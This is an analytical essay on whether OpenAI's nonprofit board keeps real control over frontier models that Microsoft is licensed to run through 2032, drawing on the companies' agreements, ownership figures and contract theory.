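# Can a mission-bound board keep control of artificial general intelligence that a commercial partner is licensed to deploy?

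## The board, the partner and the money between them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The business has relied heavily on other companies' money and computers, especially Microsoft's. In return, Microsoft has a licence to run OpenAI's models and sell products that use them. Rival laboratories Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made their own deals with large companies. If one of these laboratories builds a system at or near AGI, can the board responsible for the mission still decide how people use it when a partner already has the right to sell it?

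OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on performance at paid work, so a system could qualify without understanding or feeling anything. A program that outperformed every living mathematician but could do no other job would not qualify. The charter sets no test for AGI and doesn't specify whether manual work counts or who decides that a system qualifies. This vagueness mattered more once OpenAI and Microsoft had written AGI into their contracts, under which some of Microsoft's rights depended until April 2026 on whether OpenAI had reached it.

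### What a board owes, and to whom

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is legally responsible for them, but does not run the company day to day. In an ordinary American business corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. In practice, the directors try to raise the value of the shares. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents and may not keep its earnings for themselves, and a state attorney general, rather than any investor, oversees its assets. A nonprofit may still own or control a company that makes profits, and OpenAI's nonprofit has done so since 2019.

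A public benefit corporation lies between the two. It is a for-profit company that also commits to a named public benefit. Delaware law, which governs both of OpenAI's entities, requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but it largely leaves them to decide how. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation, a site where academics publish for general readers, points out that the board decides both how to weigh these interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. The form therefore protects directors who put the mission ahead of profit on a given occasion, but seldom compels them to do so.

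A mission-bound board has a legal duty to a stated public purpose, at least on some decisions, and not only to shareholders. OpenAI has two such boards. The Foundation's board owes its duty to the mission on every decision. The board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, may weigh profit on most matters, but on safety and security it must consider only the mission, under terms OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When this arrangement began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI committed to taking one more of them off the Group's board within a year. The scholar in The Conversation finds it hard to see how directors who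 sit on both boards could oversee themselves.

A duty to a mission is also only as definite as the mission's wording. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its purpose as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" and the clause about financial return, and kept only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The same scholar takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. That seems too strong, since the shorter wording is the one in the 2018 charter, and the agreement with California's attorney general imposes safety duties of its own. But his worry about accountability is fair, because a judge deciding whether directors had neglected the benefit of all humanity would have very little to measure them against.

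### Running a model and owning part of its maker

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training uses an enormous amount of computation to adjust the weights until the model's output is useful, and nearly everything the trained model can do depends on them. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even though producing it may be very expensive. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough computers can operate the model without asking the laboratory that trained it. They can also train it further to weaken or remove the limits the laboratory put on its behaviour.

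Most customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, and never have access to the weights. The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the host's computers, where the model runs, and the answer comes back the same way. Keeping the weights gives the host a good deal of power. It can record requests, block some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, which would stop every product that depends on it from working.

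OpenAI and Microsoft have been the main hosts of OpenAI's models. Microsoft offers them through Azure, its cloud computing business, so a bank that buys access there is Microsoft's customer. If OpenAI's board thought the bank should stop using a model, OpenAI could not close the bank's account itself, because Microsoft holds it. The board would have to rely on whatever OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allows.

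A licence of this kind differs from a shareholding. A share is a claim on part of a company's value and usually carries a vote for its directors, while a licence is permission, under a contract, to use something the company owns. A pension fund with a tenth of OpenAI's shares would have no right to run a model on its own machines, but a licensee with no shares might have the right to sell one worldwide. The permissions that matter here are deployment rights, which are the rights to run a model, build it into products and sell access to it.

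The Foundation now owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group. That share is its claim on the company's value, while its power to choose the directors comes from special voting rights that no other shareholder has. The article in The Conversation concludes from the size of the stake that the nonprofit's board has "given up nearly three-quarters of its control", which does not follow. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's when the present structure began, but it carries no power to appoint a director. If the Foundation's control is weaker than it looks, the size of its shareholding is not the cause.

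### How OpenAI came to need a partner

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would make its findings public and free of royalties. But donors seemed unlikely to pay for all the specialised chips that larger models needed, and a charity has no shares to sell. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The cap for the first investors was a hundred times their investment. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains.

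Microsoft invested $1 billion in this subsidiary in the same year but got no seat on the nonprofit's board, which left the nonprofit with the votes. According to Fortune, Microsoft received extensive rights over OpenAI's work in return for the costly cloud computing that the work required. Every later agreement has revised the terms of that exchange.

Microsoft then committed more money, including several billion dollars in January 2023. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the American securities regulator, gives total commitments of $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 30, 2026. News reports usually say "more than $13 billion", which is slightly imprecise. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, this investment reportedly entitled Microsoft to about 49 percent of the subsidiary's profits before the restructuring of 2025. The nonprofit's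 board remained legally in charge throughout, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, who was back within days.

By then the cap had become an obstacle to raising money. Late in 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, in which they could own shares without a limit on profits. OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit give up control, but it abandoned that plan in May 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the conversion. On October 28, 2025 it completed a recapitalisation, exchanging the old claims on capped profits for ordinary shares. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group and the nonprofit became OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court,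 having won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presented the outcome as good for both halves of the organisation, because the nonprofit remains in control and will have more to give away as the company succeeds. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares, which will pay out if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. This creates a conflict of interest for the board, whose job includes holding the business back when the mission requires it, but which now oversees a fortune that grows with the business. The conflict is not entirely new, since the nonprofit already stood to collect every dollar above the old cap, but those dollars were remote and hypothetical, whereas the shares already have a price.

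### Who owns what

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion and the Foundation's about $130 billion, which values the company at about $500 billion.

Microsoft's percentage has fallen since. When a company sells new shares, owners who buy none of them end up with a smaller fraction of the whole, which investors call dilution. This had begun before the closing. OpenAI (2025) stated that Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent without the then-recent funding rounds. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reported that Microsoft did not take part in another round, worth up to $110 billion, that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Microsoft's annual report puts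 its interest at approximately 25 percent in June 2026, and Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) puts it at 24 percent by September. The latest reported round, described in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), would take only about a fifth of a percentage point off Microsoft's 24 if it consisted entirely of new shares.

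The Foundation held 26 percent in October 2025. The same share sales will have reduced that percentage too, unless the Foundation received new shares to make up the difference. The dollar value of its holding has grown. It was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times, whose report is excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand.

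Dilution has reduced Microsoft's share of OpenAI but has not changed its licence. In a joint statement on the February funding round, the two companies said that the round left their intellectual property arrangements unchanged. Microsoft's rights over the models matter more than its shareholding to the question of who decides how a model is used.

Money now also flows from OpenAI to Microsoft, and in larger amounts. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about twice what it had paid in since 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the company's filing that the figure for the following quarter alone was $10 billion, or 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. These amounts are revenue, not profit, and much of the money may only cover the cost of running OpenAI's software. Microsoft does not say how much comes from selling computing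 power and how much from its contractual share of OpenAI's own revenue.

OpenAI has told prospective investors that Microsoft supplies "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, although a spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure. Microsoft, which is also a shareholder in OpenAI and licenses its technology, has listed it as a competitor since 2024.

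### The main agreements

The most recent revision, in April 2026, ended the exclusive side of the partnership, as the Austrian magazine trend's *OpenAI beendet exklusive Partnerschaft mit Microsoft* reported. OpenAI must go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, subject to a cap, Infobae adds. In order, the principal agreements are these:

- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.
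- January 2023: Microsoft commits several billion dollars more over a number of years.
- October 2025: Microsoft takes about 27 percent of OpenAI Group, and its licence now runs to 2032.
- April 2026: The companies end Microsoft's exclusivity and drop the AGI clause.

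## The argument that a licence empties the board's control

A board can keep every legal power it started with and still lose its say over how people use its laboratory's most capable system. Nobody has to break a contract or act in bad faith for this to happen. The argument has five premises:

1. The partner can run the system without a fresh decision by the board.
2. The board cannot withdraw that right in time.
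3. The partner's interests differ from the mission where it matters.
4. Stopping the partner would cost the laboratory more than it can bear.
5. No outsider will enforce the mission.

If all five are true, the board has formal but not real authority over the system. Each can also be partly true, so the board may lose only some of its control. The difference in interests matters because the board would not need to stop a dangerous model if the partner would do so on its own.

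### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, and neither knows at first which are any good. Each can spend effort finding out. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows the projects, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could land her with something much worse. Her expected payoff is

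*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her best project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of *B* she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. The middle term covers the cases in which he has real authority, which occur with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a board understood one proposal in five and its executives understood nine in ten, the executives would in effect make 72 percent of the decisions, although the board could overrule them every time.

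A subordinate gains real authority when the superior has too much to look after or a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who first see the annual report when it is finished usually have to rubber-stamp it. A part-time board asked to judge a new model a few days before its launch is in much the same position.

Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, found a similar loss of board control at OpenAI. They showed that OpenAI's lawyers had built the whole structure to put the charitable purpose first. The nonprofit controlled the general partner of one subsidiary and the manager of another, and investors signed agreements accepting that the mission outranked their returns. Yet the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 seem to have felt that he told them too little for them to supervise him. Aprill and colleagues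 concluded that when he came back, "he was in charge and not the board".

Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who gives a subordinate the contractual right to make a decision and then cannot overrule him. A partner that launches a product within the terms of its licence has such a right, so the board has also given up formal authority over that product. The argument's conclusion should instead be that the board keeps formal authority over the laboratory but has only the authority over the partner's use of the model that the contract reserves.

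### Who decides what the contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that may happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights of control, which cover whatever it omits. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then finds that a further print run would be profitable. If the contract has no term about further runs, the owner of the press decides. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding every right over it that the owner has not given away.

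Their theory is the best reply to the claim that the partner can act without the board. A licence gives the partner certain rights over the model, and the laboratory, as owner, keeps all the others. If a contract allows the partner to sell access to a model through its cloud service but has no term about retraining the model for another purpose, the laboratory can argue that retraining needs its consent. The laboratory can also limit the rights it grants, as small biotechnology companies do when they license a drug to a large one.

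How much control a laboratory keeps after licensing its AI system depends on how broad the licence is. The owner of a printing press who lets someone print one book still makes nearly every decision about the press. If a laboratory lets a partner use a general-purpose AI system in any commercial product, it keeps very few decisions, because the partner may then put the system to uses that neither side imagined when they signed. The owner would normally decide about unforeseen uses, but a licence this broad leaves those decisions to the partner.

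A model is also much easier to copy than a printing press. Grossman and Hart quote the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that an owner has much the same rights as a possessor, including the right to keep everyone else out. The owner of a press can do this by locking the door. But if a partner runs a copy of the weights on its own computers, the laboratory that owns the weights can only demand that the partner stop, and sue if it refuses. A lawsuit may take too long if the model is already doing harm.

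The laboratory can put pressure on the partner without going to court, because models become outdated quickly and the partner needs both the next model and corrections to its current one. If the danger lies in a model the partner has not yet received, the laboratory can prevent its deployment by withholding it, unless the contract requires delivery. If the partner already has the dangerous model, withholding its successor is too slow a way to halt deployment.

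*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a dispute over ice cream that shows what can go wrong when a mission-bound board tries to take back a licence. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board whose majority chose its own successors. In July 2020 that board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Three months later Ben & Jerry's amended its Israeli licence to exclude those territories, but the licensee kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on their location. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Eleven months later, against the board's wishes, Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee the rights he needed to sell the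 ice cream there permanently.

Contractual limits may therefore fail if local law overrides them, and a board that waits for a licence to expire gives others time to arrange the opposite result. But Unilever defeated the Ben & Jerry's board as the company's sole owner, and the licensee could not have done so alone. Microsoft is a minority shareholder without a say over OpenAI Group's directors, so it has no comparable power to improve its own licence.

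### The partner's own reasons for care

A company that sells a model to banks and hospitals under its own name has reasons to withdraw a dangerous one without being told to. Its customers may sue it or leave, and any shares it owns in the laboratory may lose value. As long as its stake carries no vote for directors, it cannot use the laboratory's board to pursue its own interests. After the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft gained only a non-voting observer at the nonprofit's board meetings.

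These incentives work best when a court can trace the harm to the seller and the seller can afford to pay for it. They are weaker when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people or exceeds the company's worth, because others then bear most of the loss. OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity, so it includes these losses. The mission also concerns who gains from AGI, and a partner has no duty to share the gains widely.

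Concern for reputation can also turn a company against a mission-bound board. According to Fried and Reiter, at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities after the announcement about Israel. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a short period, partly because of disappointing results in the same weeks. Here the mission board's decision damaged the company's public image. A partner would probably support a halt if its customers were already alarmed. But if only the laboratory's own researchers could see the danger, the partner might well regard the halt as the threat to its reputation.

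### Dependence in both directions

The claim that a laboratory cannot afford to stop its partner rests on what economists call hold-up. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter later. Ten years on, the mine starts to supply coal with a high ash content, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The contract allows this, and the mine's owner can charge a great deal to switch back because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A laboratory that has built its work around one partner's computers is vulnerable in the same way.

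A break with the laboratory may hurt the partner too. If the partner has built its own products on the laboratory's models, it would damage its own business by carrying out a threat to cut off the laboratory's computers. The laboratory can also reduce its dependence on the partner in advance. Hart notes that the plant's owner could have built it at an equal distance from several mines, at some extra cost in transport. OpenAI has done something similar by buying computing power from several companies.

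A mission-bound board may also accept losses that an ordinary board would not. During the crisis of 2023, an OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. Fried and Reiter recount that one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The directors gave way a few days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Hart's lecture helps explain why their legal control gave them so little power by then. He says that buying the mine would not protect the plant's owner much if the mine's manager were indispensable, because the manager could demand a huge pay rise before changing the coal. OpenAI's nonprofit legally controlled the company, but it could not make the staff stay, and Microsoft was ready to employ them.

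### Outside enforcement

Aprill and colleagues also asked who could act if OpenAI's business put profit ahead of the charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general had the clearest power, but the state leaves its nonprofits largely alone. California's attorney general might protect charitable assets within the state but had no say over who sat on the board. The federal tax authority requires a charity to have some valid charitable purpose but is generally indifferent to whether it keeps to the original one. Former directors could perhaps sue the other directors, though Aprill and colleagues doubted that they would be willing to, and almost anyone else would need a court's permission. With regulators also short of money, Aprill and colleagues expected protecting the charity to be "a heroic task".

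The attorneys general have since done more than that assessment suggested. In April 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, urged both of them to oppose the plan to take control of AGI away from the nonprofit. When OpenAI dropped that part of the plan the next month, Bret Taylor cited talks with both offices, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who attached conditions to the revised plan, promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Their actions are strong evidence against the flat claim that no outsider will enforce the mission.

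California's memorandum is weaker evidence about a licence, because it is an agreement with OpenAI and Microsoft is not a party to it. If OpenAI's directors wanted a model stopped and Microsoft, acting within its rights, kept it running, the directors would not have neglected any duty, so an attorney general would have nothing to correct in their conduct. Enforcing the mission can only make directors use the rights they still have, and they would already have signed away the right to stop Microsoft.

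### Who takes which side

Legal scholars writing about these companies often expect profit to prevail over the mission. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique and trace it to several scholars. Gad Weiss argues that a technology company with influence over an AI start-up may use it for its own ends at the expense of safety, an argument close to the one about licences. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic". In lecture slides on company law and AI, Gadinis (2026) dates the change at OpenAI to 2019, when the nonprofit kept formal control but "parallel power centers" began to form.

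Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, since dismissing the chief executive was an attempt to do so, even if it failed. Not for Private Gain argued more precisely, in a follow-up letter about OpenAI's revised plan, that the directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation said so, and that a controlling shareholder's powers would not make up for that. OpenAI Group's certificate does now require this, but only for safety and security.

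OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control, and the two attorneys general made that control a condition of not objecting. Michael Dorff, a professor of business law, told Engadget in May 2025 that special voting shares, of the kind the Foundation now holds, protect a nonprofit better than a majority of ordinary shares would. Such shares address the concern that investors could take over the board, but they do not affect what a licensee may do.

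Supporters of such structures can also point to Europe, where nonprofit foundations have long controlled companies such as Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Carlsberg (Eldar and Orberg, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, 2025). Fried and Reiter reply that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's mission fits well with its investors' interests, so it seldom has to choose between them. Critics cited by The Chronicle of Philanthropy add that the foundation has a fully independent board, whereas OpenAI's two boards are nearly the same people. Alliance for Justice, an American association of advocacy groups, holds that charities can keep control of their business partnerships by monitoring them closely, but concedes that OpenAI's directors did not foresee the power of employees who threatened to leave.

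Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that directors who answer to nobody may do too much and hurt both investors and the mission. They think OpenAI still runs this risk because its investors cannot dismiss the Foundation's board. If they are right, the board has plenty of power left. But in both of their cases the directors damaged the business without getting what they wanted. The ice cream stayed on sale, and Altman kept his job. So a board may be able to wreck a company without being able to decide how people use its products.

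### When a halt reaches only part of the use

Most of these writers focus on pressure on the board from investors, executives or staff. A licence can change the right decision even for a board under no pressure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that halting a model everywhere would avert harm of 100 at a cost of 40, for a net gain of 60. Now suppose that the partner serves 70 percent of the use and keeps the model running. If harm is proportional to use, the board's halt averts only 30 and still costs 40, for a net loss of 10. The licence therefore limits how much of the use the board can halt, and it also gives directors who care only about the mission a reason to let the model run.

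The 40 has to be a loss to the mission, because OpenAI Group's directors may not count shareholders' losses when they decide about safety. It might be useful work that the model no longer does, or ground lost to a less careful rival. If the partner serves a share *s* of the model's use, the halt is worthwhile only when 100 × (1 − *s*) is greater than 40, which means *s* must be below 60 percent.

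The example depends on losses that stay the same however little use the board can stop, such as those from staff leaving or a quarrel with the partner. If the loss instead fell in proportion to the use halted, halting 30 percent would cause a loss of 12, and averting 30 units of harm would still be well worth it. With these numbers, fixed losses must make up about 26 of the 40 before the halt stops being worthwhile.

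How much harm a halt averts also depends on how the harm comes about. Customers whom the laboratory cuts off may buy the same model from the partner, and if half of them did, the halt would avert 15 instead of 30. If the danger is that one determined person will use the model to build a weapon, access through the partner is enough, so the halt may avert almost nothing. But the board can completely stop harm from a fault in the laboratory's own app, which the partner does not sell.

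The board must also guess whether the partner would follow its lead. If the partner would follow with probability *p*, the halt averts 30 + 70*p* on average, which exceeds the 40 lost by halting once *p* is above one in seven. So a halt can be worth trying even if the partner's liability and concern for its reputation would not very reliably lead it to follow.

If the board decides against a halt, outsiders will find its reasons hard to judge, because negligent directors with the power to stop a model would also have left it running. An attorney general who examined the decision might find it sound, because it was sound once the licence was in place. The directors could have weighed the full harm of 100 only earlier, when they approved the licence or let the partner have the model.

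## What the licence gives the partner

Microsoft is licensed to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights included the models' weights when the two companies last set out the details, in October 2025. When they announced these terms, the companies mentioned no way for OpenAI to suspend the licence or end it early, but they published only summaries, and the full contract may contain one.

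### The agreements from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft put $2 billion into OpenAI in 2021, between its first investment in 2019 and a larger one in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he did not regard these sums as donations and that the partnership was partly commercial from the start.

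The changes OpenAI announced in October 2025 suggest some of the earlier licence's terms. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with others, and that its rights "now" covered models made after AGI and "now" excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. The earlier licence therefore presumably restricted Microsoft's own work on AGI, gave it no rights to models made after AGI, and made no exception for consumer hardware.

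| Agreement | What Microsoft may use | Exclusive? | Until when | Exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's models and other intellectual property | Yes, by 2025 at the latest | Some date before the end of 2032 | Models made after AGI; limits on Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI |
| October 2025: models and products | Models, including those made after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", and products | Until AGI | Through 2032 | Consumer hardware; compute thresholds if Microsoft uses the property to build AGI |
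| October 2025: research IP | Confidential development methods, and models meant only for internal use or research | Until AGI | Through 2030, or until experts verify AGI if that is sooner | Weights, architecture and code, to which Microsoft has separate rights |
| April 2026 | Models and products | No | Through 2032 | None announced |

### Research IP and everything else

The October 2025 agreement divided OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two parts. The first, research IP, consists of the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models, which might include an unpublished way of choosing training data. The second covers a model's architecture (the plan of its calculations), its weights, the inference code that runs it and the fine-tuning code that trains it further, as well as IP for data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to everything in the second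 part.

The division roughly separates making a new model from running an existing one. If Microsoft lost only its research rights, it could still load a licensed model onto its own computers, sell access to it and retrain it for a special purpose, but it would know less about how OpenAI had built the next one. OpenAI gave no separate end date for the rights to the weights and code. Those rights presumably last through 2032, as the rights to models and products do, because a licence to a model without its weights would give Microsoft little more than an ordinary customer has.

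Research IP also included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use or research. This seems to conflict with the exclusion of weights, since an internal model has weights too. Most likely, the whole of an internal model counted as research IP until OpenAI made it into a product. If so, OpenAI could not keep a powerful system out of the licence just by declining to sell it while the research rights lasted. Those rights would have ended as soon as an expert panel verified AGI. After that, Microsoft's licence would still have covered systems that OpenAI sold, through 2032, but not those it kept to itself.

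For models made after AGI, the companies added the phrase "with appropriate safety guardrails". This is the only term they announced that ties Microsoft's use of a model to safety. Guardrails could mean filters on dangerous requests, restrictions on who may buy access, or tests before a launch. The companies did not explain who judges whether the guardrails are appropriate, or what happens if they disagree. If OpenAI is the judge and may suspend the licence until Microsoft complies, its board can halt Microsoft's use of the most important models. The phrase adds little if Microsoft is the judge, beyond what the company would do anyway to protect its reputation.

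If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to build AGI itself, any model it developed before OpenAI declared AGI was subject to compute thresholds. These were set well above the computing power used to train the leading models of the time, and were presumably ceilings. If the ceiling were ten times the largest training run of 2025, and training runs grew fourfold each year, Microsoft would reach it in about 20 months. The thresholds applied to training and did not limit how widely Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI had already made.

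The exclusion of consumer hardware matters less to the board. It protects OpenAI's designs for a device, but probably not the model that runs on it. The licence still covers data centre technology, and Microsoft confirmed in its annual report for the year to June 2026 that its rights extend to "models and infrastructure".

Exclusivity had restricted OpenAI as well as Microsoft's competitors. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to release some open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and to offer API access to American national security customers on any company's cloud. OpenAI could also develop some products jointly with other companies, although any resulting APIs still had to run on Azure. Before the agreement, OpenAI had apparently needed Microsoft's consent for each of these.

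### The change of April 2026

As late as February 2026, Microsoft described its licence as exclusive. Azure was also the only cloud for OpenAI's stateless APIs, which answer each request without memory of earlier ones. This applied even when a third party such as Amazon had brought in the business.

Both kinds of exclusivity ended on April 27, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement on their amended agreement. OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud, but it must ship them first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may license them to others. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was largely approving what OpenAI was already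 doing.

The joint statement does not cover research IP. But according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, OpenAI said it had set up a process "to no longer transfer frontier research IP" beyond what Microsoft needs to commercialise. If OpenAI follows through, Microsoft will find it harder to build a rival with OpenAI's methods. The exception could be wide, though, because adapting a model for customers may require knowing a good deal about how OpenAI trained it. Limiting research transfers also does not take back any model Microsoft already has.

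The April agreement amended the October one, so terms that the companies did not mention probably still stand. That reasoning works for the hardware exclusion but is shakier for the guardrails, which applied only to models made after AGI, because the companies have dropped the clause that gave AGI its legal effect. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the guardrails now apply to any model that meets the old definition. Microsoft's could reply that, without a procedure for declaring AGI, no model counts as made after it. The compute thresholds applied until OpenAI declared AGI, so if they survive and no declaration can be made, they last as long as the licence.

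### When the licence ends

The Irish Times also reports that Microsoft will retain a non-exclusive licence after 2032, which conflicts with "through 2032" in the companies' joint statement. The joint statement deserves more weight, because the companies are the parties to the contract and the newspaper cites no source for its claim. The newspaper may have confused the licence's end date with its loss of exclusivity.

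The reporters may also have learned of an unpublished term. Software contracts often let a customer keep using the versions it already has after its right to new ones expires. Under such a term, Microsoft would receive no new models from 2033 but could run the models of 2032 indefinitely. The joint statement does not rule this out, so the published terms alone do not guarantee that OpenAI's board would recover control even by waiting.

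A July 2026 press report almost certainly repeats April's news, although it seems to describe a further revision, which would make the April terms out of date. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on July 28 that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But every new term in the article is one they announced in April: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the freedom to use any cloud, the first launch on Azure and the capped payments to Microsoft until 2030. Microsoft's annual report, which lists executives as of July 29, mentions extensions of the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026 but none later.

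### Withdrawing a model that is already on sale

Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft have both been selling a model for three months when OpenAI's researchers discover that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computer network. OpenAI's board votes to withdraw the model everywhere.

If Microsoft's products call a service that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI's engineers can carry out the board's decision themselves. They disable the model on their servers, and within hours every request from Microsoft's software either fails or goes to an older model. Microsoft then has to explain the change to its customers. It may claim large damages from OpenAI for breaking a promise to supply the service, and it may ask a judge to order OpenAI to restore it. The model stays off unless the judge does so.

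If Microsoft runs the weights on its own computers, the withdrawal goes differently:

1. OpenAI turns the model off in ChatGPT and in its own API. Microsoft's copy keeps working, because it does not depend on OpenAI's servers.
2. OpenAI tells Microsoft what its researchers found and asks it to stop. If the contract lets OpenAI suspend the licence for safety reasons, this is an instruction. Otherwise it is only a request.
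3. Microsoft's staff try to reproduce the finding. They may agree that the model is dangerous, or decide that a filter on certain requests would be enough.
4. If Microsoft agrees to withdraw the model, it must move its customers to another one and shut down every running copy, including any versions that customers have fine-tuned.
5. If Microsoft refuses, OpenAI can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continues. An American judge will generally want to know whether OpenAI is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. Evidence about hospitals would help with the harm. Without a clause that Microsoft has broken, though, OpenAI would struggle to show that it is likely to win.
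6. If the judge grants the order, OpenAI still needs some means of checking that Microsoft has complied.

Microsoft might cooperate quickly at step 3, since it would not want to be associated with an attack on a hospital, but its priorities could still differ from the board's. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Nadella was concerned about continuity for Microsoft's customers, according to his testimony as reported in The Indian Express. A company with that priority may prefer to add a filter and keep the model running while its engineers look for a better fix.

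Control of the software matters more here than ownership of the machines it runs on. OpenAI can switch off its own service even if it runs on computers rented from Microsoft.

### A right to the weights and a copy of them

Microsoft has a right to use the weights but may not have a copy. If OpenAI kept the only copy, it could refuse to hand it over and leave Microsoft to sue. If Microsoft had a copy and kept it after its right expired, OpenAI would have to make it stop using the weights. The contract settles who should win either dispute, but until the dispute is resolved, whether Microsoft can run the model depends on whether it has a copy.

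Several pieces of evidence suggest that Microsoft holds weights. Its February statement referred to its "exclusive license and access" to OpenAI's IP, which implies more than legal permission to use it. The Irish Times describes Microsoft as selling access to ChatGPT "on its own servers". OpenAI also has transfers of research IP to wind down, so it must have made some. The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to inference and fine-tuning code, which are of little practical use without the weights.

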